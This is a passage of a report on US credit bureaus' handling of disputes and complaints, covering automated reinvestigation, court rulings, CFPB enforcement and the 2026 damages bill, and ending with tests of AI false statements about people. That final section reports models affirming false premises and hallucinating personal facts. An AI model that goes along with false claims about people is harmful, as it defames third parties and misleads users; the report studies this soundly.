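| Bureau deleted or changed it because no reply came in time | 16% | 6% | 4% |

In the last period, furnishers rejected 22% of disputes outright and changed something in another 61%. But many large furnishers update an account with its latest balance whenever a dispute arrives, and e-OSCAR records that as a change even if the disputed late payment is still there. The share of people who did not get what they asked for could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 83%.

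Bureaus have accepted replies to disputes that their own files contradicted. In one of Wu's cases, a man went bankrupt in 1993, and Experian's public records section had the right year. But a Sears account in the same report was marked as part of a 1997 bankruptcy, which would keep it on the report longer. An Experian employee testified that the company would not check the court's records because the man was disputing what the creditor had reported, so the creditor was responsible for researching it. In another case, June Betts won a lawsuit over a $488 towing bill and then disputed the debt with Equifax. The debt collector confirmed the debt and raised the amount to $829, and Equifax entered the new figure.

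When a lawyer asked the TransUnion employee what happened if a person and a creditor strongly disagreed, she said, "It's up to the creditor to make the decision."

### The case for automation

The bureaus defend this system partly by pointing to the number of disputes. In 2011 they received about 8 million disputes covering 32 to 38 million items, and the law gives them about a month for each dispute. They also argue that the lender has the payment records and is in a better position to know what happened. They told the CFPB that the codes could describe most disputes fairly and completely. They said they had not forwarded documents because of technical limits, privacy concerns and the difficulty of telling whether a document was genuine.

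It is sometimes reasonable for a bureau to send the lender a code without the borrower's documents. If a borrower says a balance is out of date, the lender can settle the matter by checking the account, and the code "Disputes current balance" is enough for that. A letter from a lender is also easy to forge, and a person with a large debt has a motive to forge one. In 2006 the FTC and the Federal Reserve declined to say that a bureau breaks the law whenever it leaves documents out, although they conceded that leaving them out could sometimes produce a wrong result.

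The technical argument was weaker. As Wu points out, the bureaus were already scanning people's letters, and Equifax and TransUnion were sending the scans to contractors in Asia. Automation also works poorly for disputes where the furnisher's record is wrong. Such disputes are common, and the codes do not separate them from simple requests for an update.

Faster replies have also kept more disputed items on credit reports. When furnishers often missed the deadline, as in 2002, many items, both true and false, came off reports unchecked. Automation made it easy for furnishers to answer in time, and an item stays on the report if the furnisher confirms it, even if that takes only seconds.

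### Thirty-two seconds a line

According to ProPublica, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million lines in 2021. A line is one account or other item on a credit report. The 38 million figure is supported by the subcommittee's data, in which people disputed almost 336 million items with the three bureaus from 2019 to 2021, an average of about 37 million per bureau per year.

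Each worker's share would be about 222,000 lines. If people had handled every line, each worker would have had about 32 seconds per line, assuming a full-time year of about 2,000 hours.

They almost certainly did not handle every line. A person who disputes online picks a code from a menu, and software can send it to the furnisher without anyone at the bureau reading it. If people handled only a fraction $h$ of the lines, the time available for each was

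$$t = \frac{171 \times 7{,}200{,}000}{38{,}000{,}000 \times h} \approx \frac{32 \text{ seconds}}{h}$$

If people handled 58% of disputes ($h$ = 58%), the share that arrived by some route other than the internet in 2011, a worker had 56 seconds per disputed line. If $h$ was 10%, a worker had more than five minutes per line. One letter usually covers several lines, four or five on average in 2011, and a worker needs to read it only once, so even if people handled every dispute, they had more than two minutes per letter.

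So the calculation does not show that anyone at TransUnion decided disputes in half a minute, but it does put an upper limit on how much careful work the staff could have done. If it takes 15 minutes to read a letter, examine the evidence and compare the furnisher's reply with the rest of the file, 171 people could check about 1.4 million lines a year, or 3.6% of the total. If TransUnion's furnishers confirmed 22% of disputed items, as furnishers did across the industry in 2011–12, more than 8 million lines would have ended in rejection, and the staff could have reviewed only about a sixth of them that carefully.

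The count of 171 may not include contractors' employees, and adding them would raise these figures. TransUnion told ProPublica that it had since added staff but would not say how many.

### What courts count as an investigation

The FCRA does not say how thorough a reinvestigation must be, so judges and juries have had to decide. Each federal appeals court covers a group of states, and its rulings bind only the lower federal courts in that region.

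The leading case on bureaus is *Cushman v. Trans Union*, which the Third Circuit appeals court decided in 1997. While Jennifer Cushman was away at college, someone, possibly a member of her household, took out credit cards in her name and ran up about $2,400 in debt. She told TransUnion that the accounts were fraudulent. Its clerks asked the card companies whether her name, address and Social Security number matched the ones on the accounts. They matched, as one would expect if the impostor had used her details, so TransUnion kept the debts on her report. The clerks earned $7.50 an hour and were expected to complete ten investigations an hour, so each one cost about 75 cents in wages.

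The court ruled that a bureau reinvestigating a dispute must do more than "parroting" what a source says. Whether it has to look beyond the source depends partly on whether the person has warned it that the source may be unreliable, or it knows or should know this itself. It also depends on how the cost of checking compares with the harm that a false item could do. Cushman had given a specific reason to doubt the card companies' records, so a jury could find that asking the same companies to repeat them was not enough.

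Under this standard, a bureau can still automate routine disputes, such as by forwarding a question about a balance and accepting the answer. But if Nora sends a contract with someone else's signature, she has given the bureau a reason to doubt the debt collector, and reading the contract would cost very little. Trial courts in Missouri in 2006 and Oregon in 2007 rejected arguments that sending an ACDV was always a sufficient investigation.

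Furnishers had argued that their duty was even lighter. In *Johnson v. MBNA*, the bank MBNA held Linda Johnson responsible for a card balance of about $17,000. She said the account was her ex-husband's and she only had permission to use it. MBNA's staff testified that they confirmed her name and address and checked a code on the account, but never consulted documents such as the original application. MBNA argued that the law required nothing more. In 2004 the Fourth Circuit disagreed, holding that "investigation" implies "some degree of careful inquiry". It upheld a jury's award of $90,300.

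MBNA no longer had the application. The court said the bank could at least have told the bureaus that it could not conclusively verify that she was responsible for the debt. That answer should have led the bureaus to delete the debt.

Both rulings require the investigation to be reasonable, and a jury usually decides whether it was. Someone in Nora's position would have to sue her bureau to find out whether it did enough.

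### Disputes about what someone legally owes

Many arguments about debts concern the law as well as the facts. In *Denan v. Trans Union* (2020), borrowers said their loans were void because the lenders had charged more interest than state law allowed. The Seventh Circuit held that a credit bureau need not decide whether a loan is valid, since only a court can settle that. The First Circuit had taken a similar view in *DeAndrade v. Trans Union* (2008), where a man said someone had forged his signature on a mortgage.

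Bureaus and furnishers began to argue that many disputes were legal questions and that they had no duty to investigate them. This argument could apply widely, because "I don't owe this" is nearly always a claim about a contract, and even Nora's dispute is about which sister is liable.

Several appeals courts have since moved to a different test, under which an error must be "objectively and readily verifiable". The Second Circuit used it twice in 2023. In *Mader v. Experian*, a man said that his bankruptcy had cancelled a student loan. The court ruled that the alleged error was not readily verifiable because the law on such loans was unsettled. In *Sessa v. Trans Union*, TransUnion reported that a woman owed about $19,000 at the end of her car lease. She said that this was only the price she would pay if she chose to buy the car. The trial judge dismissed her case because the dispute was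 over a legal question, but the appeals court revived it and said that reading a contract may be enough to verify an error.

The Eleventh Circuit applied the test to furnishers in *Holden v. Holiday Inn Club Vacations* (2024). Two people who had stopped paying for timeshares argued that their contracts had ended. The court accepted that furnishers sometimes have to resolve legal questions, but it ruled against the two buyers because the meaning of the contracts was too uncertain. In *Roberts v. Carter-Young* (2025), the Fourth Circuit adopted the same test and revived a tenant's case against a debt collector. The Ninth Circuit had gone further in *Gross v. CitiMortgage* (2022), holding that a furnisher must investigate legal disputes too. In that case, a state law had wiped out the borrower's debt, and the furnisher could have worked that out.

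The outcome can therefore depend on where a person lives and whether they sue the bureau or the furnisher. Identity theft cases show how hard the test can be to meet. In *Milgram v. Chase Bank* (2023), an employee had opened a credit card in her employer's name and later pleaded guilty, but the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the bank. In *Suluki v. Credit One Bank* (2025), a woman said her mother had opened an account in her name. The Second Circuit ruled for the bank because a reasonable investigation would not have confirmed her claim.

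The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (June 2026) argues that these rulings reverse the burden of proof. Bureaus must delete what they cannot verify, so a debt should come off Nora's report if nobody can establish whether she owes it. But under the courts' test, the same uncertainty can defeat her lawsuit.

Courts normally require someone who sues over an inaccuracy to show that there was one. If an unresolved legal argument were always enough, people could remove real debts from their reports by raising questions that nobody could settle within a month. That is a good reason not to make bureaus judge difficult contracts. It is much less persuasive when a debt can't be verified only because a debt buyer never obtained the paperwork, since the buyer could have asked for it.

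### False labels that nobody saw

Even a clear error may not entitle someone to damages. In 2011 a California dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report carried a warning that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people Americans may not do business with. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, and it had attached the same kind of warning to thousands of other people.

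Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 of them, and a jury awarded each one $984.22 in statutory damages, which require no proof of financial loss, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. An appeals court later reduced the total from about $60 million to about $40 million. But TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of these people to lenders or other customers during the period the case covered. For the other 6,332, the warning had stayed in TransUnion's files.

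In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that 6,332 people could not recover damages for a misleading warning in their credit files that TransUnion had not sent out. Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. The majority compared the warning to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer, which harms nobody's reputation while it stays there. The risk that TransUnion might send out the warning later was not enough, since there was no evidence that the risk itself had harmed these people. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had given each person a right to accurate handling of their file, and that violating that right was injury enough.

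Credit bureaus still have a duty to be accurate after the ruling, but fewer people can enforce it in federal court. If Nora checks her report regularly and finds Norma's debt before any lender sees it, she may have no claim for damages. She would have a stronger case if she found the debt only after a lender refused her a mortgage.

### Settlements and enforcement

Regulators can act without waiting for someone to lose a loan. In 2015 the three bureaus reached an agreement with New York's attorney general and a similar one with the attorneys general of 31 other states. Wu and colleagues describe the terms, which the bureaus had to put into effect by September 2018. The bureaus had to send disputes about mixed files, fraud and identity theft to staff with special experience, and a bureau that confirmed a mixed file had to tell the other two. Before a bureau refused a requested change, an employee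 with the power to make it had to review the person's documents. The bureaus also agreed to keep statistics on the disputes involving each furnisher and to act against furnishers that broke the rules.

These terms address most of the faults the depositions revealed, but the CFPB continued to find similar ones. Its examiners reported in 2017 that at least one bureau was failing to consider people's documents and leaving the investigation entirely to the furnisher. Supervision brought some improvements. For example, the bureaus adopted stricter rules for matching public records to people, which led them to remove more than 90% of the lawsuit records and half of the tax liens in their files.

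In January 2025, days before a change of administration, the CFPB announced an order against Equifax, which agreed to pay $15 million. According to *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026), the CFPB found that Equifax's automated procedures had excluded legitimate documents and that its website had prevented some people from explaining what was wrong. It also found that Equifax had accepted furnishers' replies that were illogical or contradicted Equifax's own data, sent people contradictory results, and failed to stop deleted items from returning.

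Equifax settled, so no court tested these findings. But they closely resemble what Wu described sixteen years earlier, and they came more than six years after the deadline for the 2015 reforms. The order requires Equifax to review people's evidence, identify illogical replies and track which furnishers handle disputes badly. ProPublica reports that the company had about a year to make many of the changes and must comply for five years after that. The payment equaled roughly one day of Equifax's 2024 revenue of about $5.7 billion.

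The CFPB had approved a similar case against TransUnion in July 2024 but never brought it, and settlement talks ended soon after the new administration took office. In May 2025 the agency also withdrew almost all of its guidance on the FCRA.

The CFPB's lawsuit against Experian, filed on 7 January 2025, ten days before the Equifax order, has continued. The *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that Experian failed to pass on all the relevant information in disputes, sometimes including documents that people had sent, and accepted replies that were obviously improbable or came from furnishers it had reason to distrust. Experian calls the case meritless and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

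In May 2025 the judge allowed the main FCRA claims to proceed. The law firm Orrick (2025) reports that the judge dismissed two further claims of unfair practices because the CFPB had not adequately alleged substantial injury. The two sides then disputed whether the CFPB had signed an agreement to extend the time limits with the right Experian company. In October 2025 the judge rejected Experian's last attempt to have claims dismissed on that ground. According to the CFPB's page on the case, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, Experian has filed its answer and the two sides were still gathering evidence as of July 2026. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

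### Damages and the 2026 bill

With less federal enforcement, more depends on lawsuits by individuals. Under the FCRA, a company that breaks the law through carelessness must pay for the person's actual losses and legal costs. If the violation was wilful, the person can claim between $100 and $1,000 in statutory damages instead of proving a loss, and a jury can add punitive damages. The law sets no maximum for punitive damages or for the total in a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of many.

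Punitive damages can be far larger than the loss. Angela Williams, a medical transcriptionist in Florida, spent thirteen years trying to get the debts of another woman, Angelina Williams, off her Equifax report. Their Social Security numbers differed only in the order of the last two digits. In 2007 a jury awarded Angela $219,000 for her losses and $2.7 million in punitive damages.

A bill now before Congress, the FCRA Liability Harmonization Act (H.R. 5775), would change this. It would eliminate punitive damages, cap statutory damages in class actions and limit lawyers' fees, according to *Rep. Loudermilk Advances Bills in Financial Services Committee*, a statement from its sponsor's office. The House Financial Services Committee has approved the bill. The bureaus' trade association, CDIA (2026), gives the proposed cap as $500,000 or 1% of the defendant's net worth. CDIA argues that the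 FCRA is an outlier because comparable laws on lending and debt collection already cap class damages. It also notes that FCRA lawsuits rose by 37% in 2025, to 8,369.

That number of lawsuits is small compared with the number of disputes. At the 2019–2021 average of about 112 million disputed items a year, there would be one lawsuit for every 13,000 items, and some of those lawsuits concern employers and other companies. Still, a rapid rise in lawsuits could include weak claims that companies settle because a class action might cost them far more.

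The National Consumer Law Center's *Oppose FCRA Liability Reduction and Reseller Immunity Acts* (2026) objects that the cap would stay at $500,000 however many people a company had harmed, and says that it would apply to actual losses as well as statutory damages. Split among the 8,185 people in the Ramirez case, $500,000 would have come to $61 each, compared with the $984.22 the jury awarded in statutory damages alone. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million, 200 times the proposed cap, to settle a separate suit over a coding error that gave lenders wrong credit scores for three weeks in 2022 (Law360, *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*).

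The limit on legal fees may matter more to individuals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of A Substitute to H.R. 5775* (2026), a revised text for the committee's meeting on 30 June, would limit costs and lawyers' fees to $100,000 or 40% of actual damages, whichever is lower. Under that limit, Angela Williams's lawyers could have recovered up to $87,600 from Equifax. If Nora could prove that Norma's debt had cost her $2,000 in extra interest, the limit would be $800, which would pay for very little of a federal lawsuit. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that opposes the bill, warns in its *Statement for the Record* (2026) that people with complex cases would find it nearly impossible to hire a lawyer.

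## Complaint data on the bureaus from 2019 to 2026

A person whose dispute fails can complain to the CFPB for free and without a lawyer. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of credit reporting complaints rose almost fortyfold, while CFPB pressure on the bureaus grew and then fell away. The complaint records therefore resemble results from an experiment on how a correction channel handles heavy use, although nobody designed the experiment and the bureaus themselves record the main outcome.

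### How a complaint travels

Suppose a bureau has confirmed Norma's furniture debt on Nora Ellwick's report, and Nora fills in the CFPB's online form. The CFPB forwards her complaint to the companies she names, usually within a day, but does not decide who is right. The companies have 15 days to reply to her and the CFPB through a secure website, or 60 days if they first send an interim explanation, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026).

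A 2003 amendment to the FCRA requires the CFPB to pass a complaint to the credit bureau if the person says their file is wrong and appears to have disputed it already. The bureau must then check whether it met its legal duties and report what it did. About half of the complaints the CFPB sent to the three bureaus between January 2024 and June 2025 were of this kind, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025).

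The company closes the complaint by choosing a category. "Closed with monetary relief" means the company paid the person, which almost never happens in credit reporting. "Closed with non-monetary relief" usually means that a bureau changed the person's report. "Closed with explanation" means the person got a written answer but no relief. A company can also return a complaint with an "administrative response", for example because it suspects fraud or thinks a third party filed it without permission.

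The relief rate is the share of complaints that a company closes in the first two categories. It measures how often a bureau reports changing something, which may not be what the person asked for. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) describes someone who wanted old addresses taken off their file. Equifax reported updating the address, but the person said it had deleted the correct address and kept the wrong one. As in the FTC's audit, a change doesn't prove that the item was wrong.

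### From 150,000 complaints to 5.8 million

The CFPB received a little over 150,000 complaints about credit and similar reports in 2019. In 2025 it received 5.8 million, out of 6.6 million complaints about all financial products.

The 5.8 million complaints came from fewer than 5.8 million people, because one session on the CFPB's website can produce complaints against up to four companies, and some people come back repeatedly. Of these complaints, 5.1 million were about the three national bureaus, so if everyone had complained about all three, there would have been at most 1.7 million sessions.

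The number of complaints is also a poor guide to the number of errors. The CFPB's state totals for 2025, divided by 2020 census populations, give about 43 credit reporting complaints per 1,000 residents in Georgia and 1.5 in Vermont. Georgians may have more debts to dispute, but their reports are unlikely to contain nearly thirty times as many errors. Most of the gap probably reflects who complains and how often.

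In a June 2026 statement, the CFPB named several causes of the increase. Credit repair firms use the complaint process as a business tool, and social media influencers urge their followers to complain. New businesses try to raise people's scores by disputing accurate information. AI tools can draft complaints or act as a person's agent. In its annual report, the CFPB went further and blamed AI agents for helping "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints.

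The CFPB has not estimated how much each cause contributes. AI can't explain the start of the rise, because complaints about all products rose from 352,400 in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Complaints have roughly doubled each year since 2023. AI tools may well have contributed to that growth, but so may the other causes.

AI has made it harder to tell who wrote a complaint. The bureaus had been treating similar wording as a sign of a credit repair firm, and they told a House subcommittee that they also looked at envelopes, fonts and ink colour. In its 2023 report, the CFPB printed a dispute letter written by ChatGPT and pointed out that many people could get letters with the same phrases, so a bureau might reject a letter that someone had sent on their own behalf. A bureau could just as easily mistake a credit repair firm's letters for consumers'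 own, since the firm can have a chatbot word each one differently. Any dispute channel for AI output would have to deal with both mistakes.

### What happened when the bureaus stopped screening

The three bureaus reported relief in nearly 25% of complaints in 2019 and in less than 2% in 2021. Most people who complained in 2020 and 2021 got one of two form letters. In the first, Equifax and TransUnion often wrote that they were passing the complaint to their ordinary dispute department, and they did not tell the CFPB the outcome. In the second, all three bureaus, but mostly Experian and TransUnion, wrote that they suspected a third party was involved and would not respond. One of these letters gave as a possible reason that the complaint resembled at least twenty others from the previous 45 days.

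By late 2020 the bureaus were closing most complaints within a few days, too quickly to have investigated many of them. Between 2019 and 2021, two of the three also cut the staff who handled disputes and complaints. Equifax went from 1,300 people to 1,040, which it attributed to automation, and TransUnion went from 255 to 171. Experian increased its staff from 550 to 730.

The bureaus argued that they were filtering out complaints without merit. A study they commissioned found that nearly half of complaints appeared to share wording with others, and described this as a sign that credit repair firms were involved. In August 2022 the head of their trade association, CDIA, called such complaints "bogus". But the bureaus' filters had also rejected complaints from people who copied sample letters that the CFPB and the FTC publish for this purpose.

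In January 2022 the CFPB concluded in a report that the bureaus had mostly failed in their legal duty to review these complaints. Experian and TransUnion relaxed their screens at about the same time, and Equifax followed in late April. This let the CFPB test the bureaus' argument that the screens mainly removed bogus complaints. If that were true, the complaints that got through the screens should have been stronger, on average, than the mostly unscreened ones that came later. So the CFPB took complaints from each period that had received an individual answer, and kept only those handled by staff who worked in both periods.

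The bureaus reported relief in 14% of complaints under strict screening and 56% afterwards, the reverse of what their argument predicts. Nearly 24,000 people whom the bureaus had screened out got relief on a later complaint.

This test can't separate the effect of the screens from the effects of other changes made at the same time. The bureaus also became slower, with almost 64% of complaints taking 30 days or more in August 2022, so staff may have investigated more carefully, or deleted items more readily because the CFPB was watching. Either way, the bureaus' own choices had kept relief low in 2021, and relief rose when they changed those choices.

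The CFPB also compared how the bureaus treated identical complaints. It took thousands of cases from July 2022 in which a person had sent the same text and attachments to all three on the same day. It counted how often each bureau labelled its answer as relief, and then searched the replies for words such as "update", "remove" and "delete":

| Bureau | Complaints | Labelled as relief | Reply suggested relief |
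|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 8,693 | 0.6% | 51% |
| Experian | 8,454 | 29% | 28% |
| TransUnion | 8,685 | 45% | 42% |

Judging by its letters, Equifax was changing reports about as often as TransUnion, but it closed those complaints "with explanation", so its labels made it look as if it was helping almost nobody. The keyword search of the letters is crude, because a bureau can write "update" without fixing anything, but it is enough to show that the labels were misleading.

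The comparison also shows that the bureaus handled identical complaints differently, as they had with the disputes in the FTC's audit. One victim of identity theft sent each bureau a complaint listing the same seven accounts. TransUnion confirmed one, updated two and deleted the rest. Experian confirmed all but one, and Equifax replied that it had opened an investigation.

### The fall in relief in 2025

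Under the Biden administration, the bureaus' relief rates rose to about ten times their 2020 level, according to ProPublica's analysis of the CFPB's data. Experian reported relief in nearly 20% of complaints from 2024 but less than 1% from 2025. TransUnion's rate began to drop in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax, which had just agreed to a CFPB order to repair its dispute process, showed no similar decline.

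ProPublica and consumer advocates point to weaker enforcement. Russell Vought became the CFPB's acting director in February 2025 and quickly ordered it to stop nearly all its work. The agency later dismissed six cases concerning credit reporting, monitoring or repair, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center told ProPublica that only a lawsuit or a regulator makes the bureaus try.

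The timing of Experian's fall is consistent with this explanation, even though the fall begins with complaints from early January 2025, before Vought arrived. Experian's rate averaged below 1% over the whole of 2025, so it can't have kept up its 2024 rate for more than about 5% of the year's complaints, or two to three weeks' worth. But the data list each complaint under the date the CFPB received it, and Experian was taking nearly 60 days to reply, so it would have answered most of January's complaints in March, after he arrived.

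Equifax's steady rate is also suggestive, since it received much the same complaints as the other two, often from the same people in the same session. But this comparison covers only three companies, and Equifax differed from the others in more than one way. Equifax's order did not specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB. Throughout 2025, Experian was fighting a CFPB lawsuit over its handling of disputes, which should have given it a reason to be careful. If enforcement explains the difference, a binding order must have worked much better than a pending case.

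The bureaus blame illegitimate complaints. Experian wrote to the CFPB in July 2025 that the vast majority of recent ones were of this kind. A flood of baseless complaints would indeed lower the relief rate even if a bureau treated every valid complaint as before, but only by so much. If the number of valid complaints stays the same while the total rises from $N_{2024}$ to $N_{2025}$, then

$$r_{2025} = r_{2024} \times \frac{N_{2024}}{N_{2025}} \approx 20\% \times \frac{2.7\text{ million}}{5.8\text{ million}} \approx 9\%$$

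(The 2.7 million is 85% of the 3.2 million complaints of all kinds in 2024, the share that the CFPB (2025) gives for credit reporting.) So if Experian's complaints grew in line with the total, its rate should have fallen only to about 9% even if every additional complaint was meritless, but it fell below 1%. Meritless complaints could explain a drop as large as TransUnion's, but only if its complaints doubled within a few months and Equifax did not get a similar increase.

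The figures for suspected fraud do not support Experian's "vast majority" either. In 2025 companies returned about 470,000 complaints to the CFPB because they suspected fraud, 8% of those they received. One national bureau, which the CFPB does not name, made more than 90% of these returns. The same form reaches all three bureaus, so one is unlikely to have attracted nearly all the fraud. That bureau was probably using a much looser test. The CFPB's December 2025 report does identify Experian as a bureau whose administrative responses had increased.

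But those returns can't explain Experian's relief rate. The CFPB leaves complaints returned for suspected fraud out of its public database, which appears to be what ProPublica used. If Experian was removing mainly baseless complaints, its relief rate among the rest should have gone up.

A third possibility is that the bureaus changed how they labelled their answers. The CFPB reported in June 2026 that companies had been using different definitions of "closed with non-monetary relief". In 2022 Equifax reported almost no relief while changing half the reports people complained about, and Experian may have started doing the same in 2025. As some evidence against this explanation, the CFPB concluded in its 2026 annual report that companies generally chose a category that matched their written reply. When they chose the wrong one, though, it was usually "explanation" for someone who had received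 relief.

The CFPB also points out that the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up 62% from 1.3 million in 2024. But complaints roughly doubled, so the combined rate of relief fell, even by the CFPB's numbers. It was 41% of the 5.1 million complaints about the bureaus in 2025, down from at least 48% in 2024. The 2024 rate is a minimum because that year's total of 2.7 million includes complaints about other companies.

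These totals are consistent with ProPublica's findings. If the 2025 complaints were split evenly, each bureau received about 1.7 million, and Experian gave relief in fewer than 17,000 of its share. Equifax and TransUnion must then have given relief in about 2.1 million of their combined 3.4 million, or roughly 60%. Since TransUnion's rate was falling for part of the year, much of the increase must have come from Equifax.

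The evidence is fairly strong that Experian changed what it did and was not simply overwhelmed. The evidence is much weaker on whether Experian stopped correcting reports or stopped labelling corrections as relief. The CFPB has Experian's replies to people, which would probably settle this. It could also repeat its July 2022 comparison on complaints from 2025, but its December 2025 report has no similar comparison.

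TransUnion gave a more specific explanation, telling ProPublica that it had started redirecting third-party complaints to "a more appropriate" internal channel when they had too little documentation. That sounds a lot like the letters of 2020 and 2021. As with those letters, nobody outside the company can see how many of the people affected get their reports corrected.

In spring 2026, four Democratic senators asked the bureaus to provide data on disputes, complaints and staffing by 14 May, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers*. Rebecca Sheppard, the accountant whose complaint to the CFPB had failed, sued all three bureaus in January 2026. TransUnion settled shortly after ProPublica published her story, and the case against the other two was still pending when ProPublica reported the settlement.

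### The 2026 changes to the complaint process

Since February 2026 the CFPB has made it harder to file a complaint. In November 2025 it asked the public to comment on its complaint form and received three comments, all from industry trade associations, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. One association suggested a prominent notice at the start, and the CFPB added a similar one on 4 February.

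Before complaining to the CFPB, people now have to confirm that they have already disputed the item with the bureau, and they must wait until it has answered or 45 days have passed. Otherwise the CFPB may stop processing the complaint. It warns on screen that premature complaints get in the way of people who followed the process. The CFPB made these changes on its website without formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Manatt's *CFPB Updates Complaint Portal and Seeks Public Input on Intake Process*.

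Asking people to try the bureau first is reasonable because a bureau can fix a simple mistake without involving a federal agency, and the FCRA's rule on complaints applies to people who have already disputed. Since 2020, around 90% of people who complain have said they already tried the bureau.

The bureaus' records often conflict with consumers' accounts of having filed an earlier dispute. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37% of complaints and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's figure was usually above 90%. The same kinds of people were complaining to all three, so differences this large probably come from the bureaus' record-keeping. In 2023, the CFPB thought inaccurate answers from the bureaus were the more likely explanation.

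The CFPB is considering a new category that would let bureaus return complaints from people who have not disputed first. If Equifax and TransUnion applied it using their current records, they could return well over half of these complaints, and many of the people who filed them would have to start again.

The CFPB announced further changes on 24 June 2026. Anyone who creates an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number. The CFPB also plans to check postal addresses and may add a category for users who appear to be abusing the process. In *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, the National Consumer Law Center objects that the CFPB did not explain how it would tell abuse from a legitimate complaint. Trade groups have also asked the CFPB to restrict repeated complaints from one internet address. Cooley reports that this could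 shut out people who use library computers.

A phone check would stop some bots and be very little trouble for most people. It would work less well against a credit repair firm whose clients hand over their codes, and it wouldn't establish whether a debt is real.

The June changes came with a new manual on how companies should use each closure category. Consistent labels would fix one of the worst problems with the data. But relief rates from before and after mid-2026 will not be directly comparable, because a change in a bureau's rate may only mean that it has adopted the new definitions.

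On 14 August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing people's written accounts in their complaints and its charts of the data. For more than ten years, people could choose to make these accounts public. The CFPB argued that the accounts are unverified and one-sided, don't always describe a violation of the law, and needlessly harm companies' reputations. It moved the old accounts to an online reading room and will still collect new ones and share them with other agencies.

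The accounts were one-sided, and nobody could have calculated an error rate from them, but they had other uses. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly*, describes repeatedly using them to find problems for ProPublica's investigations. Outside researchers could also compare the wording of the accounts to estimate how many complaints came from templates. That estimate is the best possible public evidence for the bureaus' own claim about credit repair firms. For new complaints, the accounts are now available only to the CFPB, the agencies it shares them with, the companies, and anyone who obtains them through a freedom of information request.

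## Tests of how often AI systems are wrong about people

There is no equivalent of the CFPB's complaint database for AI companies, and evidence about their errors comes from a few small tests. Most of these tests cover people with a public profile. Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, reviewed several widely cited surveys of privacy research on language models and found that none discussed whether statements about people are accurate. They also searched incident databases and legal complaints for false AI statements about people and found very few documented cases, though they believe many more go unreported.

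### One person, many rates

A false-statement rate always belongs to a particular person, claim and set of questions. Take the claim that Nora Ellwick has a fraud conviction. If $p_q$ is the probability that an answer to question $q$ contains the claim, and $w_q$ is the weight given to that question (the weights add up to 1), then the rate is the weighted average

$$F = \sum_q w_q \, p_q$$

A tester estimates each $p_q$ by asking the question many times in fresh conversations. Suppose 20 runs of each question give these invented results:

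| Question | False answers, web search off | False answers, web search on |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is Nora Ellwick?" | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0 of 20 |
| The same question in German | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| "Write a background check on Nora Ellwick" | 4 of 20 (20%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| "Has Nora Ellwick been in legal trouble?" | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

If all the questions are weighted equally, the false-statement rate is 15% without web search and 5% with it. But perhaps 85% of the people who look Nora up ask, in English, who she is, and each of the other questions accounts for 5%. The rates would then be 7% and 1%. A published rate therefore means little without the questions and their weights.

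Results also vary by chance. A question that produces six false answers in one batch of 20 could easily produce four or nine in the next. Zero false answers out of 20 is weak evidence of safety, since a system that gives false answers 14% of the time would still give none in about 5% of batches that size.

Experiments on general knowledge suggest that differences like these are realistic. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false statements, first alone and then as part of a routine task. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the statements when they stood alone but only 10% inside a task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99% to 68%. The tasks also discouraged unrequested comments, which probably explains part of the drop. Still, a manager who asks a chatbot to draft a letter about Nora's "fraud conviction" is making a similar request.

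*Pushback in a Haystack*, another 2026 experiment, reports how seven models responded to false exam-style statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Four of the seven refuted the statements outright less often in Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba than in English. When the user was looking for study material or academic papers, 29% of responses partly affirmed the false statement and partly disputed it. Such answers are hard to count, so testers need a rule, preferably fixed in advance, for whether an answer like "some sources connect Nora Ellwick with a fraud case, although this is unconfirmed" contains the claim.

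Web search usually reduces errors. In a test on law, medicine, research and programming, Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong in about 30% of cases with search and about 60% without it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. But search could raise the error rate for a particular person, such as Nora, if the model has no information about her and the search finds her namesake's trial.

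### Questions about people with a public record

OpenAI has its own test of facts about people, PersonQA, which its *o3 and o4 mini system card* of April 2025 describes as a set of questions and publicly available facts. OpenAI recorded how often a model answered correctly and how often it hallucinated, or gave a false answer. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reports a hallucination rate of 16% for o1, compared with 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, which are newer models.

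Those models are out of date, and PersonQA figures for 2026 models are hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes filtering to reduce the personal information in training data. This should make a model less likely to reveal private details, but the effect on false statements is less clear, because a model with less true information about someone may either guess or decline to answer.

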